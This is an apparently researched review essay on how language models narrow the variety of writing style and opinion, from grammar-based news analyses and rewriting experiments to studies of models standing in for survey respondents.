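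A classifier that used only the 66 features picked the correct source out of seven for 66 percent of passages, compared with 14 percent by chance. It mistook only 4.2 percent of the models' texts for human ones, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. Classifiers that distinguished a single model's texts from human ones were typically right 93 to 98 percent of the time. A simpler method, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, was right only about 75 percent of the time for the base models. So the base models differ from people more in how they combine features than in how often they use each one.

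These habits also depend on the kind of text. Reinhart and colleagues applied the classifiers to scientific abstracts, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. Classifiers trained on text from base models did no better than chance, but those trained on text from instruction-tuned models still did, which suggests that assistants from different companies share some habits.

### Two generations of models writing news

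*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) analyzed complete sentence structures using the English Resource Grammar, a set of explicit rules that linguists have developed over more than two decades. A program applies the rules to analyze each sentence as a combination of named constructions, and it rejects strings that the rules don't allow. In "crashed, killing all on board", for example, it labels the last four words as a subordinate phrase built from a participle.

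The grammar also gives every word a lexical type, a category narrower than "noun" or "verb". For example, "said" in "critics said the plan failed" has the type for verbs that take a whole clause. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), which applied the same grammar to an earlier set of models, gives the example of "law", which has two types because it can be used in two ways in a sentence.

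The human texts were opening paragraphs from *New York Times* articles, one set from late 2023 and early 2024 and another from spring 2025. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph. Six older base models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families continued the openings from the earlier set, and six newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, continued those from the later set.

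Gude and colleagues measured variety with the Shannon index, which is the entropy of the distribution of constructions, and the Simpson index, which is the probability that two randomly drawn constructions differ. People used more varied constructions than any of the models, and the newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones did. The older models used more varied lexical types than people did, while the newer models used less varied types than people did. The newspaper's own writing hardly changed between the two periods.

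Sentence length shows the narrowing more directly.

| | Mean length in tokens | Sentences of up to 15 tokens | Fragments | Sentences the grammar could parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% | 13% | 93.4% |
| Older base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 10–13% | 96.4–97.7% |
| People, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 12% | 94.8% |
| Newer instruction-tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 2% | 97.9–98.5% |

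Journalists mix long sentences with short ones and fragments, while the newer models almost never write short sentences. The models' long sentences are also fairly simple. For sentences of 41 to 45 tokens, the program took an average of 36 seconds to analyze one by GPT-4o and 52 seconds to analyze one by a 2025 journalist. The figures for human variety may be slightly too low, because people wrote more sentences that the grammar couldn't analyze.

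The cause of the change between generations is harder to identify. The newer models differ from the older ones in size and training data as well as in post-training. They also needed an instruction to write as a professional journalist, with a suggested length of two or three sentences, which may have encouraged long sentences. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the same model is therefore better evidence that post-training matters.

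The journalists also had more information than the models. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. They suggest that training against false statements caused this. But a model given only a headline has no record of what anyone said. It can invent quotations, as base models do, or leave them out, along with the constructions that go with them. The models' writing may therefore be less varied partly because they had less information.

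Because both indices pool all the articles, they also can't separate variety within an article from variety between articles.

### A richer vocabulary that is less like people's

Greater variety can also make a model's writing less like people's. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, asked 240 people to write an essay on whether it is better to have broad knowledge or to specialize. Half were native speakers of English, and each half was divided equally among four levels of education. Four ChatGPT models each answered the same question 30 times.

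The simplest measure of vocabulary is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has nine words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.67. The ratio falls as a text gets longer and words recur, so Kendro and colleagues averaged it over every stretch of 50 words. They also measured five other aspects of vocabulary. The last column of the table shows how far the models' average is from people's, in standard deviations, calculated from the study's test results.

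| Aspect | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Number of words | 3.3 |
| Abundance | Number of different words | 3.6 |
| Variety | Share of different words in each stretch of 50 | 2.4 |
| Evenness | How equally the text uses its different words | 1.9 |
| Dispersion | How rarely a word recurs within 20 words | 2.7 |
| Disparity | How far the words share meanings | 0.8 |

Kendro and colleagues found that the models had a more diverse vocabulary than people on all six measures, although some models matched some human groups on disparity. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from people. GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest essays of the four models, yet it scored higher than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on variety, evenness and dispersion, which don't depend on length. The human groups did not differ reliably from one another, so the models did not simply write like highly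 educated people or native speakers.

The models already scored higher than people for variety of vocabulary, so a newer model with a richer vocabulary, or any other method that increased the variety, would have matched human writing less closely.

No single index can replace the others. The older models in Gude and colleagues' study had more varied lexical types than people but less varied constructions. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) assesses vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately. The distances in the table also don't measure whether the models' essays differed from one another as much as people's did, because thirty essays could all have an unusually rich vocabulary and still use nearly the same words.

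### A shifted average and a reduced spread

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) measured how far the average style of model-written text differs from that of human text. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of English or Czech texts and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. To measure style, they combined many grammatical features into a few broad dimensions, such as how narrative a text is.

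Human texts also change as they go on. In English, the later parts averaged 1.5 points lower than the openings on a dimension from informational to personally involved writing. Milička and colleagues therefore expressed each model's shift relative to the uncertainty in this human change. Most models made English texts more informational, with more explicit references that can be understood without knowing the situation. They hardly changed how narrative the texts were, and a few combinations of model and prompt stayed close to the original style throughout. Because most shifts go in the same direction, mixing the output of several models wouldn't cancel them out.

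To measure spread, *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (Zanotto and Aroyehun, 2025) analyzed about 468,000 texts from people and 11 models in eight domains, including poetry, recipes and news. It described each text by about ten features and calculated the text's distance from the average for its source. The standard deviation of these distances was larger for people than for the models. This is an imperfect measure of spread, because texts that were all equally far from the average would score zero, however great the distance. But an analysis with embeddings trained to capture style also found that recent models varied by similar amounts.

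Zanotto and Aroyehun found that chat models tended to resemble people more than base models did, whereas Reinhart and colleagues found the reverse. The difference may come from how the texts were generated. Reinhart and colleagues gave their models 500 words of human writing to imitate. Zanotto and Aroyehun's dataset includes texts for which the program always chose the most probable next word, which makes base models repeat themselves.

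A narrow model can also look closer to people than it is. Treat each text's style as a point, and let σ_h² and σ_m² be the average squared distances of human and model texts from their own averages. Let d be the distance between those two averages. For randomly chosen texts, the expected squared distances are:

two human texts: 2σ_h²

a human text and a model text: σ_h² + σ_m² + d²

The second value is smaller whenever σ_m² + d² is less than σ_h². For example, if σ_h² is 1, σ_m² is 0.2 and d² is 0.3, the values are 2 and 1.5. The model's average is wrong and its variance is only a fifth of the human variance, but its texts are still closer to a typical human text than other human texts are.

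This may explain a result in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, where human writers differed more from one another than from any model. Gude and colleagues describe such a model as an "average" writer. We would expect this result from a model that is near the middle of the human range and varies too little, so it isn't evidence that the model reproduces human variability.

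### Models as individual speakers

If each model has its own habitual style, one might compare it with a single person instead of a population. Linguists call a person's habitual way of using a language an idiolect, and Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Language"* that models have something similar. They took essays that six models had written in 2024 about climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation, and gave the same prompts to six mostly newer models. Each model in the second group produced up to 1,000 texts per topic.

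The models' writing habits differed greatly. In the texts on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200. An earlier Haiku had used about 2,600, so habits can change within a model family. Rudnicka and Juzek also compared how often the models used 150 common words. In two new runs with different random seeds, an older model, Mistral 7B, used these words at almost identical rates, which suggests that each model's habits are stable from run to run.

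In the same analysis, all six models from 2024 lay on one side of the main dimension, and five of the six from 2026 lay on the other. The older models favored formal words such as "individuals" and "significant", and the newer models favored words such as "because", "but" and "not". So models have individual styles but also share a style with others of their generation.

Rudnicka and Juzek compared the models' texts with posts from a Reddit debating forum and Reuters articles by known authors. One person's texts generally varied more than one model's, and different people varied more than different models. This suggests that models reproduce too little of the variation both within one person's writing and between people.

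However, the design favors that result. The human texts were not answers to the same prompts, so one person's texts could differ because they covered different subjects, while a model answered one prompt up to a thousand times. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.5 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which reduces their variation. A fairer test would have people and models write about the same range of subjects. The direction of the difference is plausible, but its size is unknown.

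### What happens when a model rewrites human texts

When models write from scratch, their texts can differ from people's because the content is different. Rewriting removes much of this problem, because the original text supplies the content. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) combines a rewriting experiment with an analysis of published writing. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets.

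Sourati and colleagues chose 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote each text in response to ordinary requests, such as to rephrase it or correct its grammar. The researchers then gave every version a complexity score, which averaged four measures of vocabulary and the typical distance between grammatically linked words.

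Both sets contain the same texts by the same authors, so a difference in spread must come from the rewriting. Sourati and colleagues tested the difference with Levene's test, which compares how far scores typically lie from the middle of their own set. A change in the average score alone doesn't affect the result. The table gives the change in variance for two of the twelve requests.

| Model and request | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
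|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, correct grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, correct grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, correct grammar | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the twelve changes in variance are statistically significant reductions, which Sourati and colleagues summarize as 21 to 50 percent. This is equivalent to a fall of about 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the scores. The smallest reduction for the Reddit stories could be due to chance, and in one case the variance rose, so rewriting doesn't always make texts more uniform.

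The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning. In 87 percent of cases, the similarity between the embeddings of the two versions was above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. But the style could change a great deal. In one story, a person tied to a chair could still turn from side to side. In the academic-style version, this became "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

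### Which traces of the author survive

Variation in style can carry information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues tested whether this information survives rewriting, using essays, speeches and other texts by people whose age, politics, personality or moral values they knew. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

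| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

The average fall is only about six or seven points, but the classifiers were not much better than chance to begin with. Rewriting removed about 85 percent of their advantage over chance for age, and between 36 and 52 percent for the other traits. It also biased their errors towards identifying the writers as older people, men and Democrats, with strong moral concerns but less empathy.

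Some well-known cues to a writer's traits survived rewriting. Texts by neurotic people still contained more negative emotion words (a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.19 before), and texts by people who valued purity still contained more religious words (0.21 both times). Women's texts still contained more social words than men's, but the difference in negative emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

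Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting removes cues selectively, but some of their evidence is weak. They count the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, yet the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Correlations this weak can lose significance after a small change that would leave a strong one significant. The classifiers' results are better evidence that information about the author was lost.

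Even those results have two possible explanations. The information may be gone, or it may have taken a form that classifiers trained on original texts don't recognize. To find out which, Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, trained a second classifier on rewritten texts. If it did as well on those texts as the first had done on the originals, no information would have been lost.

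Four open models polished short messages that people had rated for hostility, politeness and other qualities. One message changed from "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". After Llama 3.1 8B had polished the messages, the correlation between a classifier's hostility ratings and people's fell to 42 percent of its previous value. Retraining the classifier on polished texts closed 39 percent of the gap. Much of the information was therefore still unavailable to that classifier, although a more powerful one might recover more.

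The loss depended on the model and on the signal. Qwen3 14B changed only a tenth of the words and kept at least 94 percent of every social signal. Llama changed about a third of the words and lost much of the hostility and politeness, but kept nearly all of the irony and empathy. Translating the messages into German and back changed a fifth of the words yet kept at least 89 percent of each signal, so changing words does not by itself explain the loss. Llama also removed profanity from 82 percent of the messages that contained it. Chen and Chen cite another experiment in which writing assistants also made essays more neutral.

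The effect of a fall in variance depends on which differences are removed. An editor who removes only accidental differences makes texts more alike and may make their writers easier to understand. In Chen and Chen's data, Llama did nearly the opposite for hostility, removing 95 percent of the variance that tracked people's ratings and only 11 percent of the rest.

### Convergence before chatbots

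Rewriting experiments show what models can do to a text, but not how much they have changed what people publish. Sourati and colleagues looked for such a change in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,000 computer science abstracts. They calculated the variance of the complexity measures for each month since January 2018 and tested whether the trend in variance changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

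Variance fell after the release in all three collections, but the earlier trends differed. In abstracts, variance had been falling since at least 2018, and the decline became nearly three times as steep after the release. Reddit stories had no clear earlier trend. In local news, variance had been rising slightly, then dropped suddenly and kept falling.

A change in trend at that date doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. Sourati and colleagues therefore used a detection program to estimate the share of machine-written texts in each month, and tested whether this share helped to predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news. The result for Reddit is fragile, because the test looked back over 20 months and ChatGPT had been available for only about 24. The measures' averages also rose over the same period, so the style of writing changed as well as its variability.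 Some of the measures have an upper limit, and scores near it have less room to vary.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) give another reason not to attribute the whole trend to chatbots. They trained classifiers to recognize an author's native language from an English abstract, and applied them to 1,200 abstracts of language technology papers. The abstracts came from eight groups, including British and American English, and from three periods: up to 2015, 2016 to 2022, and 2023 to 2025. Neural machine translation became widely available at the start of the second period, and GPT-4 at the start of the third.

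One classifier's accuracy fell from 73 percent in the first period to 63 percent in the third, and the other's fell from 72 to 59 percent. Guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. Most of each fall came between the first and second periods, before ChatGPT. The further fall after 2022 was not statistically significant, but with 400 abstracts per period, the test could easily miss a real fall of five points.

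Japanese, Korean and British authors became harder to identify, and the classifiers mostly mistook the British authors for Americans. Chinese and French authors did not follow this general trend. Some features of the writing converged mainly after 2022. For instance, French, German and Italian authors came to use fewer articles ("the" and "a"), which brought them closer to East Asian authors, so the convergence was not simply a move towards native English.

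Better translation tools are a plausible cause of the early decline, but the study can't isolate their effect. The classifiers used titles as well as abstracts, so the decline could also reflect research topics that were once typical of particular countries becoming common everywhere. Utami and Sasano also inferred native languages from authors' names and affiliations, which misclassifies some people who grew up abroad.

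Even so, both studies found that academic writing was becoming more uniform before chatbots existed. Utami and Sasano then had recent models rewrite the abstracts from all three periods. The rewritten abstracts lost some traces of the author's native language, and the classifiers' performance fell by more than it had over the three periods. Published academic writing could therefore become much more uniform if more authors have models rewrite their texts.

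## Survey answers and the spread of opinion

To compare two essays, researchers must decide which differences matter. Opinion surveys largely avoid this problem because everyone chooses from the same few answers. Researchers also know how people's answers are distributed, because polling organizations have already asked each question of a large, representative sample of a stated population. Surveys can therefore show whether a model reproduces people's disagreements as well as their average opinion.

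### A five-point example

Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Share choosing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Mean | Variance | TVD from people | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 26% |
| Narrow model | 0, 5, 90, 5, 0% | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Spread-out model | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20% |

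All three means are the same, so comparing averages would show no error. But the narrow model's answers have only a twelfth of the variance of the human answers. The number of people needed to estimate a mean with a given precision is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who used this model's answers to plan a survey would recruit only a twelfth of the people needed.

The variance in a population combines differences between groups with disagreement inside them. If the people in the example belong to two equally large parties whose average answers are 2.5 and 3.5, the gap between the parties contributes 0.25 to the variance and disagreement within them contributes 0.95. A model that answered 2 for every member of one party and 4 for every member of the other would produce a variance of 1.0, close to the human 1.2. But it would remove all disagreement within the parties and double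 the gap between them.

### The opinions models give by default

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter and compared the resulting distributions with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

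Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of the order of the answers. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all", but TVD is 1 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other by how far along the scale it has to go. They divided this by the largest possible distance and subtracted the result from 1 to get an alignment score. Each of the 60 groups matched the public as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

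The answers of OpenAI's base model davinci matched those of very conservative Americans with a score of 0.772 and those of very liberal Americans with a score of 0.768. For the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. A shift towards liberal opinions can't fully explain the change, because the match with very liberal people also got worse. Another likely cause is that text-davinci-003 varied its answers very little, typically giving a single answer a probability above 0.99. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. They resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reproduce the disagreement within those groups.

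The alignment score is not very sensitive to missing disagreement. In the five-point example, the narrow model would score 0.825 and the spread-out model 0.90. The base models' scores of around 0.8 are therefore weak evidence that the models reproduced the range of opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. This improved most models' scores a little, but by similar amounts for every group, so models still represented the same groups worst.

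### Models as stand-ins for groups of people

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, made the case for using language models in place of survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 first-person backstories with demographic details and collected its answers as a "silicon sample". They argued that a model contains many biases, one for each group whose writing it learned from, and that a suitable backstory brings out the bias of the group being simulated. A researcher can also choose the mix of backstories to correct for groups over-represented in the training text. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, the simulated answers reproduced patterns of attitudes in American surveys.

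If a model has learned a mixture of writers, giving it a backstory makes some of those writers more probable. The method reproduces the spread of opinion only if the model preserves the differences among people who share a backstory. Later comparisons found that models often don't preserve these differences. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite findings from 2024 that synthetic surveys can match overall statistics while missing individual variation and the relationships between variables.

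Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that models misportray groups, getting wrong what members typically think or say, and flatten them, making the simulated members too alike. They argued that the way developers train models makes both errors likely.

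Skobelev and colleagues measured the spread within groups directly. They used two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. They grouped respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, education and country, then asked four small models with assistant training to answer as a member of each group. For each question and group with at least 60 respondents, they divided the chance that two of the model's answers would match by the chance that two people's answers would. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. In the five-point example, the narrow model's ratio is about 3.1.

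For three of the four models, the median ratio on each survey was between 1.6 and 2.9, and each of the three had its highest ratio on the World Values Survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios close to 1, so even similar models were not all narrow. However, a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a model favors the same answers as people. All four models have only two to four billion parameters. Fine-tuning them on survey answers brought their ratios close to 1.

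Models can also exaggerate how closely people's opinions are linked. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. The simulated respondents' answers were much more closely correlated than real people's, so knowing one answer makes it easier to predict a simulated person's other opinions than a real person's.

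Models' errors about subgroups may cancel out in the total. The polling firm Verasight found that models could estimate overall percentages for common political questions to within four points. But Morris and Leff (2026) note in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that these totals combined many errors about subgroups.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of survey data in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. They tested 15 models against seven surveys from sources including the US Census and the British study Understanding Society. They checked the distributions of single variables, the associations between pairs of variables, and predictions from several variables at once. They also checked the order of events in people's lives and how that order is related to people's other characteristics. The models tended to reduce the real variety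 of people to a few simplified types, much as the hypothetical model above reduced each party to one opinion.

Xie and colleagues gave the models little information about each person. Fuller descriptions might make the simulated people differ more from one another, but they would not necessarily restore the variation among people who fit the same description.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

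Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 sets of human answers to questions about moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality and politics, from people in more than 130 countries. They scored 45 models with the formula

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, equal split))

A model scores 100 if its spread of answers matches people's exactly, 0 if it is no closer than an equal split between the answers, and below 0 if it is further away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 40.8. The best base model scored 15.9, and nine models scored below 0. Larger models did better, but additional reasoning didn't help.

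These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a faster and a slower way of simulating respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both still produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement increased, and disappeared when the entropy of people's answers reached about 80 percent of its maximum. On the most divided questions, the base models did better. The entropy in the five-point example is 91 percent of the maximum, so it resembles the questions on which post-training lowered the score.

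The researchers attribute this to post-training, which tends to concentrate probability on one answer. The scoring formula may also contribute. When people are divided almost evenly, an equal split across the answers is very close to the human distribution and therefore hard to beat. In the five-point example, the narrow model would score −150, while the spread-out model would score 0 even though it contains no information about people's opinions. A base model could therefore do better than an assistant on divided questions just by giving every answer a similar probability.

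Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. The post-trained models' stated percentages were closer to people's answers than their probabilities were. The score of 40.8 therefore measures how well a model can describe the spread of opinion. Repeated answers from the same model would probably reproduce that spread less well.

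Scores fell when the prompt asked for the answers of a particular group. Across the five models tested, the average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and only 1.2 for gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions.

### Option order, wording and the choice of population

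A model's answer can depend on how the survey presents the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that the models they tested had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A. Suppose a model is given two options and chooses A 70 percent of the time, whichever option it labels. The model would appear to have a clear opinion if the options were always in the same order, but each option would get 50 percent of the answers if both orders were used equally often.

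When the researchers averaged over all possible orders of the options, the base models' answers were close to an equal split, which was too spread out. Some of the models' apparent opinions came from the order of the options. This supports the suspicion that base models can do well on questions that divide people without representing how people are divided.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested how the order of answer options and the wording of questions affect Llama 2 models' answers. Changing the order of the options shifted answers by an average of 25 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 46 points in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding typing errors to the same questions shifted answers by no more than about 2 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Swapping "allow" and "forbid" shifted the smaller model's answers by 60 points. Order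 and wording affect people's answers too, but the models' biases generally differed from people's.

These effects make any result from a single version of a question unreliable. Santurkar and colleagues' results held when they changed the prompt and the order of the options, so these effects don't explain the narrowness they found. A preference for one letter also couldn't explain why text-davinci-003 matched the most common views of liberals and moderates.

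Another objection is that a survey describes only one population. The human answers in Santurkar and colleagues' study came from the United States, and some respondents may have concealed unpopular opinions. A model that differs from Americans may be closer to people elsewhere. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research in which naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52 on European Social Survey questions. Some errors in the average therefore arise because the prompt doesn't specify a population.

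The choice of population does little to explain why the models' answers vary less than people's. Hardly any large population would give 99 percent of its answers to one option on a contentious political question. Skobelev and colleagues also named a group in each prompt and compared the models' answers with that group's, but the answers of three of the four models still varied too little.

### Whether synthetic samples are useful

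Researchers still disagree about whether models can stand in for respondents. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, concede that results so far have been limited but argue that the remaining problems are tractable. They recommend prompts with more context and fine-tuning on social science data.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that prompt changes and fine-tuning may make simulated answers good enough for developing a hypothesis, but that they don't provide the statistical guarantees researchers normally need to confirm one.

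A sample can also be adequate for one purpose and not another. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) checked whether simulated answers matched those of the corresponding individuals, had the same overall distributions, and kept the same relationships between variables. The models matched people only partially, and how well they did depended on which property was tested. A company ranking several products may need only averages in the right order, while a study of political polarization needs the right spread within and between groups.

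The evidence that language models can predict individuals' answers is especially weak. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, 2026) compares four models with simpler statistical methods fitted to human answers from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Given a person's demographic details, no model predicted individual answers better than the best simple method, and on the World Values Survey every model did much worse. Predicting individual answers is a different test from matching the spread of opinion, because making the best guess for each person can produce a distribution that is far too narrow.

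Researchers also have many ways to produce a synthetic sample. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines the choice of model, the temperature or amount of reasoning, the demographic details supplied, and how a scale's questions are presented. Even three options for each of these four choices would give 81 possible samples. Researchers need human answers to tell directly which sample is closest to people, but if they have those answers, they may not need the synthetic sample.

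### Opinions in free text

Most conversations with a model don't offer a list of answers, so a forced choice may not show what the model would write freely. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model first writes an answer, which is then converted to a rating by using embedding similarity to compare it with reference statements for the points on a scale. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's rankings of the products at about 90 percent of the reliability of repeated human surveys.

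The distributions were also fairly realistic, with a similarity above 0.85 on a measure based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If this similarity is one minus the gap, the narrow model in the five-point example would score 0.75 and the spread-out model 0.90. A similarity above 0.85 is evidence that the distributions were not extremely narrow, but an equal split could also score that high. Some of the spread may come from the conversion, because a text that resembles several reference statements adds probability to several points on the scale.

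Flattening can also occur in free text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe how GPT-4o fills stories about Black protagonists with expressions such as "finna" and "chile", which reduces a varied group of speakers to a caricature.

A model's narrow range of opinion can also affect what people write with its help. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. Of these 55, 28 used it little or not at all to produce text, and 27 used it heavily. The share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among those who wrote without a model, or about 1.7 times as large.

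The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants decided how much to use the model. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them, so the model may not have caused all of the difference. GPT-4o classified each essay as neutral or not, and it may have mistaken a balanced style for a neutral position. Heavy users did report that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

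A second experiment avoids the problem of who chooses to use a model. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with expert feedback and the students' revisions. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions changed the embeddings of their essays slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction.

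The researchers' reading of the essays suggests that this common direction was towards support for self-driving cars, so models don't always make an argument more neutral. Even a request to correct only the grammar could alter the conclusion. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently, which turned an open-ended doubt into a condition for going ahead. Sourati and colleagues used high embedding similarity as evidence that rewriting preserved meaning, but this measure could easily miss such a change.

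Abdulhai and colleagues also studied opinions with practical consequences, using peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review a detection program classified as human-written and one it classified as model-written. The model-written reviews put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility, and their scores averaged a full point higher. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain the change in emphasis. But the reviewers who relied on a model may have had different priorities to begin with.

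## Conversation replies before and after assistant training

Most of the narrow answers described so far came from assistants, so they don't show whether base models vary as people do. Kang and colleagues make the strongest case that base models do. They argue that a base model keeps the mixture of writers it learned from, and that assistant training replaces this mixture with a single voice that hardly depends on the context. They therefore recommend base models for simulating the people who talk to chatbots.

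### Matched models in five sets of conversations

Kang and colleagues tested seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. Each model wrote eight versions of one participant's next message in a real conversation, but each conversation context had only one human reply. The contexts included 1,024 each from Reddit, from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of conversations with chatbots. Another 807 came from MultiWOZ, where people make bookings and ask about a city, and 306 came from DialOp, where two people plan a trip.

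The base models received only the transcript, ending with the name of the person whose turn it was. The post-trained models also received an instruction to continue as the user. The two groups therefore differed in their prompts as well as their training.

In one DialOp conversation, a participant had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other participant opened by asking how they were. The person replied that they were fine, and the base model gave the same answer. The post-trained model's reply was an immediate request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Messages from post-trained models contained an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes, compared with about one for people and base models. Some of this gap comes from the counting. Post-trained models tended to repeat wishes word for word, and the language model that counted the wishes recognized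 these more easily.

### Perplexity on human replies and on the model's own

A model that matches people should assign about the same perplexity to human replies as to its own. The table shows both perplexities for four of the pairs on Reddit.

| | Base: human replies | Base: own replies | Post-trained: human replies | Post-trained: own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 |
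| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 |

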